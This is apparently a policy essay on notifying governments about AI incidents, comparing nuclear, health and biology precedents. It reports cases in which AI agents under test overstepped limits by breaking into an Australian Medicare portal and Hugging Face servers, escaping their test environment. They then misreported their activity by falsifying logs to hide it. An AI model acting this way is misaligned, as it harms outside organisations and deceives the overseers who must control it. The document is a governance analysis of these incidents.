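The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, but the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A company that trusts its isolation of the model will find no such risk and report nothing, a weakness the bill shares with Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. The bill partly makes up for this by giving outside verifiers access to the largest developers' records at any time. A verifier that learned of the test and saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

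Whether the SAFE AI Act covers a test on isolated machines depends largely on whether the test counts as internal deployment. Even if the Act did not cover the test, officials working inside the company would probably hear about it.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It covers shutdowns and incident reports, not advance notice, and it may not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

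### Other countries are not on the list

If the agents in this example had escaped and damaged a hospital's computers in Brazil, the Brazilian government would have received no warning under any of these rules. The Seoul commitments have the same limit. The companies promised to share sensitive details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", and Belfield follows that wording.

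Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a market large enough to set terms for foreign ones. The EU has such a market, and American companies must notify it about models they sell there. Its leverage comes from that market, so it is weakest for models that a company does not release. Anyone can read published reports, but under SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the report on a particular model is due only when the company deploys it.

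A home government could pass on what it learns to other governments, as the International Law Commission's draft articles would require for activities within their scope. But none of the AI rules or bills described here is known to require this, and California's emergency office does not conduct foreign policy. Few governments are ready to exchange such information. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public documents and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. It also found marked gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders.

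Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, which would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes and monitor whether national rules met a common standard. The agency could receive notices for all its members. Belfield estimates that building it could take decades, and it would have to persuade the United States and China to trust it with information about their best models.

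A much shorter notice, modelled on the 1988 missile agreement, could start sooner. For the hacking test, the company's government could send other countries the dates, the network addresses from which any stray traffic would come, and a telephone number for someone able to stop the test. The notice would not describe the model, but foreign network operators could use it to recognise the agents and block them.

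The sending government would benefit too. Without notice, a country that detected a skilled intrusion from an American data centre might mistake it for an American attack, as Russian radar crews mistook a research rocket for a missile in 1995. But a third party could use the notice to disguise its own attack as an escaped test. The notice should therefore go to national cybersecurity agencies, not the public, and the company should keep logs of its agents' actions as evidence.

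### Secrets, overload and old thresholds

Companies worry that notices will help their competitors. The dates and size of a run reveal roughly when a model will appear, how good it will be and what it cost. Belfield proposes publishing limited information and giving the rest only to trusted recipients. A company could, for instance, announce that its security is adequate but tell only its government which attackers it could withstand. Some of the information is also hard to keep secret, since anyone with satellite images can find a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power.

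Notices to a home government can include capability figures, provided that government can protect them. Notices to foreign governments should leave these figures out, because a rival state is not a trusted recipient and the figures could speed up a race.

A regulator could also receive more notices than it can handle. Belfield assumed in 2024 that only a few companies would carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each. That now looks too low, because Epoch AI's projection for models above 10^26 FLOP implies roughly one new model a week worldwide between 2027 and 2030. One agency could read a notice a week, but if it also spent 30 days testing each model, it would have about five under review at any time and would need a large expert staff.

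A government's capacity to test models matters more than the number of notices it receives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release, but developers may release them anyway if CAISI misses its deadline. It concludes that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. The American AI Security Act would depend on the NSA's capacity in the same way.

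Notices of internal tests could be far more numerous, because a developer may run thousands of tests a year. Developers could describe routine tests in one periodic report and send individual notices only for tests that might reach computers outside the company. The extra paperwork should not be a great burden. Belfield notes that companies already have the information on the pre-training list, and that writing it up would cost a tiny fraction of the price of a frontier run.

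Fixed compute thresholds become outdated in two ways. As companies buy more chips, ordinary models pass the threshold and regulators focus on the wrong models. As training methods improve, developers can also build dangerous models below the threshold. A small model trained on the outputs of a larger one can gain many of its abilities with much less computation. Belfield acknowledges that the case for rules based on compute would be much weaker if developers became much more efficient or could spread training across many sites.

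The usual reply is to review the threshold regularly and combine it with other tests. The European Commission may raise or lower its threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run, which closes one loophole. But it would let the regulator raise the 10^26 FLOP threshold, not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would have to ask Congress for a new law.

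## Warning other countries after an experiment goes wrong

Advance notice does not help with accidents that nobody expected. Governments have agreed in detail how to warn each other about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. They had no comparable arrangement for AI in June 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia.

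### The nuclear convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government warned no other country. Two days later, instruments at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station detected radioactive dust on a worker's shoes. Swedish officials ruled out a leak of their own and questioned Moscow, which admitted the accident that evening. By then, other governments had lost more than two days in which they could have told farmers to keep cows off contaminated grass.

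That September, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It sets out four duties:

1. A state must act when an accident at a reactor or another covered facility releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material may cross a border and affect safety there.
2. It must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It can do so directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which it must inform in either case.
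3. It must then send details as they emerge, such as the likely cause, the amount released and the weather, and answer other countries' questions.
4. Every member must name a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

"Forthwith" is not a number of hours, and notice of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

The convention failed in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. No government reported an accident, even after the IAEA asked. A large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, most probably to Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied it. The levels in the rest of Europe were too low to hurt anyone, so Russia could also have argued that the release did not matter for safety abroad. As with Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, the convention's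 weakness is that the state that caused the problem is the first to judge whether it counts.

### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations, whose current version dates from 2005, bind 196 countries. They give health officials a decision tool with four questions:

- Is the event's impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
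- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a health event if it answers yes to any two of the four questions in the International Health Regulations. It must always report a case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, even a single one. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify the WHO, so the process should take no more than three days. Each country has a focal point on duty around the clock. The WHO can also follow up press reports and rumours, and the country must give it a first reply within 24 hours.

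This tool is easier to apply than the nuclear trigger because officials don't need to know the cause of an outbreak or wait for deaths. For a cluster of severe, unexplained pneumonia, they can already answer yes to two of its questions.

Wuhan had a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause in December 2019. The WHO learned of it on 31 December from a notice on the city health authority's website, not from China's designated contact point under the International Health Regulations. It asked for information the next day and got an answer on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus's genome by then, but it wasn't made public until 11 January, when one team published it without official permission. The regulations contain no penalty for late notification.

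Notification rules do little for countries that report promptly. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had banned flights from southern Africa. A company that expects lawsuits or new restrictions if it reports an AI accident has a similar reason to keep quiet.

### The Medicare breach

The statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, publishes health spending totals and is popular with researchers. OpenAI had asked an agent to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent ran on an experimental model that the company never meant to release, without the full safeguards of its public products.

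Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach and its aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency and turned to the Medicare portal. It got past the access controls and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

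Some reports give the wrong month for the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates it to 18 July. The outlet's later *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) gives 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when the breach happened.

| Step | Dates in Australia | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most |
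| From that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least |
| From the email to the first person who dealt with it | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| From the email to senior offices | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |
| From senior offices to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

Senior offices therefore learned of the breach 92 days after it happened, and the public after 97.

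No reporting deadline would have shortened the first delay, because a deadline starts only when somebody discovers the incident. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs after a larger incident in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the review covered 50 petabytes of data and that AI flagged material for people to examine. The health regulations come closest to solving this problem, since they oblige countries to watch for outbreaks as well as report them. OpenAI has asked California to impose a similar duty on companies, which would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

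Almost any deadline would have shortened the second delay. Counting from 12 August, the health regulations' 24-hour deadline would have required notice by 13 August, New York's 72 hours for AI incidents by 15 August, the EU code of practice's five days for serious cybersecurity breaches by 17 August, and California's 15 days by 27 August. None of these rules clearly applied to the breach, but even the longest deadline would have cut the delay by about half. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September.

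A named contact, which both the nuclear convention and the health regulations require, would have solved the problem of the unread email. It might also have shortened the nine-day delay by several days, but Australia was responsible for part of that delay. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the weakness in its portal, and it told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, the same day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard four days later.

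The email's wording probably contributed. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability", the term independent researchers use when they find a flaw in someone else's website, so a reader could easily have missed that OpenAI's own system had broken in.

The email also wrongly stated that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) summarises the company's public statement of 28 September, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that trusted the email might not have changed its passwords. Four weeks of checking before the first notice did not make it reliable, which weakens the case for waiting until an investigation is complete.

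### Australia's response and OpenAI's explanation

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Altman to express "extreme concern", then announced the breach in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. He complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. ABC News reports that an official inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian security agencies had not noticed the breach. Marles called the incident a warning about technology developed "without guardrails in place", but said the data was not particularly sensitive. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. It has since set up a taskforce and is planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

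OpenAI says it trains and tests models on detailed research questions, which they are supposed to answer from published statistics. According to its statement, this model had difficulty finding the figures and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". The company found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records. It also identified activity at three other Australian agencies, most of it less serious. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its response as well as for the breach.

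The company then cut off live internet access in these research environments and paused some training. It maintains that its current monitoring would have detected the behaviour and alerted staff at once. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that it also promised a task force of independent experts to improve coordination between AI developers and governments. Albanese softened after the apology, and Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) quotes him as calling the company constructive and open since the breach became public.

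### Hugging Face

OpenAI began its review because of the July break-in at Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in.

OpenAI had several warnings. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May its models had reached the open internet from the test environment, and that a team inside the company noticed. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The break-in began on 11 July, 46 days after the first of these warnings and 14 days after the second.

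Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had started even earlier, taking over two Hugging Face accounts and beginning to probe the site by 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* notes that he and other researchers saw no proof of a breach at that stage. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this activity.

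None of these signs involved harm to people abroad, so a rule that required notification only after such harm would not have covered them. A rule for near misses would have required a report in May. The report might not have gone to Hugging Face, because nobody yet knew it would be the target, but a regulator could have asked why the test was still running.

Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, established the order in which people found out:

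1. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, and contained it.
2. The FBI learned of it before OpenAI realised what had happened.
3. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, without knowing whose.
4. OpenAI then realised that the agents were its own.
5. The two companies first spoke about the attack on or around 20 July.
6. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

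OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not identify any. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that the company had been in touch with the US government since learning of the breach. Neither company is known to have sent foreign governments a separate warning.

As after Chernobyl, the victim raised the alarm. Hugging Face could do so because it is a technology company that watches its servers closely. Services Australia noticed nothing, and a small hospital or a poor country's ministry would probably miss an incident too, so the developer's own warning matters most for the victims least able to detect one themselves.

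Over the following months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar accidents in which their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Google did so only after a newspaper asked about it.

### What the AI incident rules cover

| Rule | What a company must report | First deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
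| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | State government |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A developer's loss of control over a model qualifies if it results in death or bodily injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it did not meet that condition. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity, so this clause arguably applied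 to them. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, nevertheless concludes that the law did not cover the incident. He contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, a broader bill by Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

The amendment OpenAI now wants would fill this gap by covering conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would very probably cover the Medicare breach, since the agent retrieved internal files. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, so its position has changed a great deal.

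OpenAI has signed the EU code of practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act. Its reporting deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches and ten for a death. Companies can send a short first report and add to it later. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that the European rules may not cover the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

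None of the three requires the government that receives a report to warn another country, and neither do the rules on advance notice. California could have received a perfect report on 13 August while Services Australia still knew nothing. Ordinary data-breach laws would not have helped either, because they generally require the organisation that held the data to report the breach, and here that organisation did not know that anyone had broken in.

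### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can report a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

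- Cases that are ready to publish should come out within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation should come out within twelve.
- Complex cases, including those that may require notice to third parties, have no fixed deadline.

OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the third track, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The Medicare breach presumably would have too. The framework therefore has its firmest rules for incidents that stay inside the company and its loosest for those that affect outsiders. Publishing a weakness before the victim has repaired it would invite criminals to use it, which is a reason to delay publication, but the company can still warn the victim privately at once.

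The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what qualifies. The six cases it released on the first day did not include the Medicare breach. Earlier in 2026, its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and officials who knew about this chose not to disclose it. The company later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A stricter rule would leave less discretion over whether to disclose such events.

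The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI is working on ways to report incidents to the US government and hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. In October, Singapore's government said that it and others had asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to alert those affected as soon as the company was confident that something had happened, but he would not commit to a number of days. He argued that governments should set the deadlines, since some want a thorough analysis first and others want to know straight away.

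A first notice followed by updates would satisfy both groups. The nuclear convention and the EU code already work this way. Requiring notice only once a company is "confident" is also risky, because the company can always investigate a little longer.

### The Paris Call and the US–China channel

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies that signed will find it harder to defend staying silent after an incident. But OpenAI could have signed the call in June and still sent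 the same email in September, because the text doesn't say how soon an alert must be shared.

The United States and China are building a separate channel for AI incidents. American officials announced it just before a September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

Experts who spoke to VOA in the following weeks disagreed about what the channel should carry. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Only Triolo's trigger would have covered a breach like the Medicare one.

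Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement included this. As of early December, neither government was known to have published a trigger, a deadline or a contact for the incident channel, so the channel is best described as an intention.

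Missile launch notices between the United States and Russia suggest that a channel for warning about failed AI experiments could work even between hostile governments if the messages contained very little information. In 2013 the two countries agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for messages about cyber incidents as well as missiles, so there is a precedent for adding a new subject to an existing channel.

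### When an incident should go abroad

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose eight criteria, which an official would work through in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? Military uses, for example, are not.
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm.
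4. Does it stand alone, or is it part of a pattern that officials should assess together?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
6. Would containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Is there irreversible harm with consequences beyond the country where it happened?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a risk other developers or countries may share? If so, send an alert even though nothing went wrong.

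The Medicare breach passes the first two tests. Whether it passes the third depends on the meaning of "loss of control". The agent did something its developer had not authorised on a computer in another country, which seems enough. A stricter reading would require that the developer could not stop the agent, and there is no sign that OpenAI tried and failed. The breach would then score low for severity, but it would still reach the last step because it exposed a weakness in testing that Anthropic, Google and Meta shared. Australia would have received at least an alert under either reading.

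These criteria suit AI better than the nuclear convention's because they do not depend on a known physical release. But they are slower to apply than the health regulations' four questions. An official on a night shift could assess the third criterion in minutes, while the fourth to seventh might take days. Gomez and Machado themselves warn against thresholds that people can't test under pressure, such as whether an incident infringes EU law on fundamental rights.

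They identify two further faults in existing rules. One is requiring confirmed harm, as SB 53 does for loss of control. The developer who first sees a problem usually cannot see its later effects, so by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to prevent more. The other is judging each incident alone. Small intrusions at four Australian agencies look trivial individually but together suggest a problem with how a company tests its agents.

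Excluding military uses would make a treaty easier to sign but would leave out some of the worst possible incidents. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both countries' leaders should learn quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. Rivals may need a separate military hotline for such warnings.

### The missing links

A warning has to travel from the company to the people who run the affected computers, and three parts of that route are missing.

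The first is **an agreed trigger**. A factual trigger would work best, for the same reason that launch notices work better than Article IX. For example, notice could be required when an AI model in training, testing or internal use gains unauthorized access to a non-public system in another country. A company can establish this from its logs without predicting any harm. Judging by the number of incidents since July, this trigger would produce a lot of notices, so most should go only to the owner of the system and its national cybersecurity agency. Ministers need to hear about incidents involving government systems or critical infrastructure, and about repeated failures by the same developer.

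Governments also need named contacts. Most countries with a cybersecurity agency could publish a phone number for AI incidents within weeks, and the agency would know whom to call at a hospital or a ministry. The contact needs the authority to wake people up. Otherwise a warning could sit inside a government for nine days, as OpenAI's did, even if somebody reads it immediately.

Getting companies to report incidents to their governments is the hardest part. Triolo told VOA that both the United States and China would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such general federal duty, so it can pass on only what companies volunteer or officials discover. If OpenAI had told the US government about the Medicare breach in August, the *Corfu Channel* principle would have given that government a strong reason to warn Australia,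 but a company with no duty to report can spare its government that responsibility by staying silent.

Companies should not send warnings only through their home governments, though. A government in a trade dispute with the victim's country might delay a notice, and each extra office that handles it adds time. The nuclear convention lets states warn each other directly as long as they also inform the IAEA. A developer could similarly contact the victim and the victim's national agency at once, with a copy to its own government. The parties would then agree on when to publish. The Australian documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

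A company that faces prosecution for what it reports will consult its lawyers before warning anyone, but a promise of immunity would remove a reason to test agents carefully. American aviation has a workable compromise. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule and report it to a confidential NASA system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the regulator, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI experiments could reduce penalties for prompt notice and increase them for delay, while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

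Contacts also need practice. The IAEA runs regular exercises in which member states send and answer mock accident reports, and these reveal out-of-date numbers and unread messages before a real emergency. A single test message to Services Australia's public inbox would have shown that staff checked it only once a day.

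## How biologists have paused their own research

Several times, biologists have stopped promising experiments before anyone was harmed. The best-known pause began in 1974 and concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms.

### Recombinant DNA

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, worked with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. His colleague Robert Pollack worried that recombinant molecules with tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in laboratories and in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others gave *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. Several scientists then asked the US National Academy of Sciences to act, and its president asked Berg for help.

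The result was a letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that their strains did not already carry
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria

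The eleven signatories, who included Cohen, asked only for caution in putting animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that the danger was possible rather than demonstrated and that the pause would delay or prevent some worthwhile research. So that the pause could end, they proposed that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and that scientists from many countries meet early in 1975.

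The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. That can only be true of open research. At about the same time, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that later engineered antibiotic-resistant strains of dangerous bacteria.

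The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* ended most of the pause after seven months. It set four levels of containment to match the estimated risk, ranging from lab coats and a ban on eating to airlocks and compulsory showers. Riskier work would also need weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The participants continued to defer experiments with DNA from highly dangerous organisms, with toxin genes, and with more than 10 litres of any culture that could make harmful products. The decision was not unanimous; James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed the restrictions.

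The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. At one level of biological containment, on average only one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines applied to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Since the NIH paid for the vast majority of this research, the threat of losing its money was serious. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that other federal agencies later adopted the rules for the work they funded, but private companies could ignore them. Boyer co-founded one such company, Genentech, in 1976.

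Congress passed no law on the subject, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months and then adopted its own ordinance. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were small, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines.

### Bird flu that spreads through the air

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. After a public outcry, the teams announced a voluntary 60-day pause on 20 January 2012, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). The flu researchers who signed the statement came from eight countries and included staff of two US government health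 agencies.

The signatories promised not to do work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* quotes a second promise, not to experiment with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. The pause did not cover publication, and both teams published their methods while it was in effect.

The researchers had set a date for resuming work but no criteria for deciding whether it was safe. They extended the pause while governments reviewed laboratory safety. Dutch advisers approved an enhanced version of the second-highest safety level, but Canada required the highest. *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, October 2012) argued that scientists with their own government's approval should resume work.

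Avian flu researchers ended their pause on transmission studies in January 2013, after about a year. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared that the aims of the pause "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". Scientists with American funding had to wait for the US government to settle its rules. There is no sign that any signatory broke the pause, but the people who wanted to resume the research were also the ones who decided that the aims had been met.

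### When the government stops the money

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better able to spread through the air between mammals. The White House also asked researchers who already had grants to pause such work voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review of proposals involving possible pandemic viruses.

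President Trump ordered a broader halt in May 2025. The policy that followed, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the policy covers any biological agent that could cause serious harm to society, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of agents. Borderline projects can be funded after an independent review. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

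The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the new policy is so vaguely worded that it could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University believes the policy is meant to scare scientists away from all infectious-disease research.

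The 2014 pause was temporary while officials worked out a policy, whereas the 2026 rule has no end date and is closer to a permanent ban on funding. Neither stops a company that uses only its own money. Universities that take federal funds must now monitor some research that others pay for, but the administration would need a law from Congress to cover private work in general.

### Heritable genome editing

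In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Because their father carried HIV, He Jiankui had tried to make the girls resistant to it by disabling a gene called CCR5. Doctors already had safe ways to stop a father from passing on the virus. The edits were heritable, so the girls could pass any mistakes on to their own children.

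The organisers of a 2015 summit called the birth of gene-edited babies irresponsible until scientists could show that the method was safe and society broadly agreed, but they avoided the word "moratorium". The organisers of a second summit, held in Hong Kong days after He Jiankui's announcement, judged trials still too risky. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, they also thought it was time to define a path towards such trials.

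A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. He has since returned to gene-editing research without government support, as Foong reports in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025).

In March 2019 Eric Lander, the head of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a moratorium. Cohen (2019), in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* describe a plan with these steps:

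1. Governments pledge not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years.
2. After that, a country that wants to permit a particular use gives public notice.
3. It consults other countries, perhaps for two years.
4. It evaluates openly whether the use is justified.
5. It establishes that its own society broadly supports going ahead.

The plan starts as a moratorium and then becomes a duty to give notice and consult, after which the country makes its own decision and nobody else can veto it. The plan does not cover laboratory research on embryos or edits to a patient's non-reproductive cells, because children do not inherit those changes. Lander accepted that nobody could jail a country for breaking the pledge and proposed to rely on "international opprobrium".

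Cohen reports several objections. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who had signed the 1974 letter, agreed that heritable editing was not yet safe but thought the dispute was about words. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, pointed out that many countries already banned it and feared that a formal moratorium would cost researchers funding. Jin-Soo Kim of Seoul National University thought it would do more good to investigate and punish He Jiankui. Lander agreed that something like a moratorium already existed, but he wanted countries to settle how it should end, which national bans had not settled.

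BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* contains a harder objection, that a moratorium would probably not have stopped He Jiankui either, because he worked in secret and ignored a clear scientific consensus. The objection is correct but incomplete. At least half a dozen scientists knew what He was planning or had already done, and they kept it confidential at his request. *Nature*'s editors proposed a public register of approved embryo research and a way for scientists to report dangerous work. Both ideas would have given these scientists somewhere to take their concerns, which a pledge between governments would not.

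Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubt that either a moratorium or ordinary law would work. They propose that researchers and clinicians develop an "informed adaptive consensus", backed by existing indirect controls. Consensus alone had already failed to restrain He Jiankui, so those controls would have to provide most of the restraint.

Governments never adopted the 2019 plan. If they had done so at once, its five years would have run out in March 2024.

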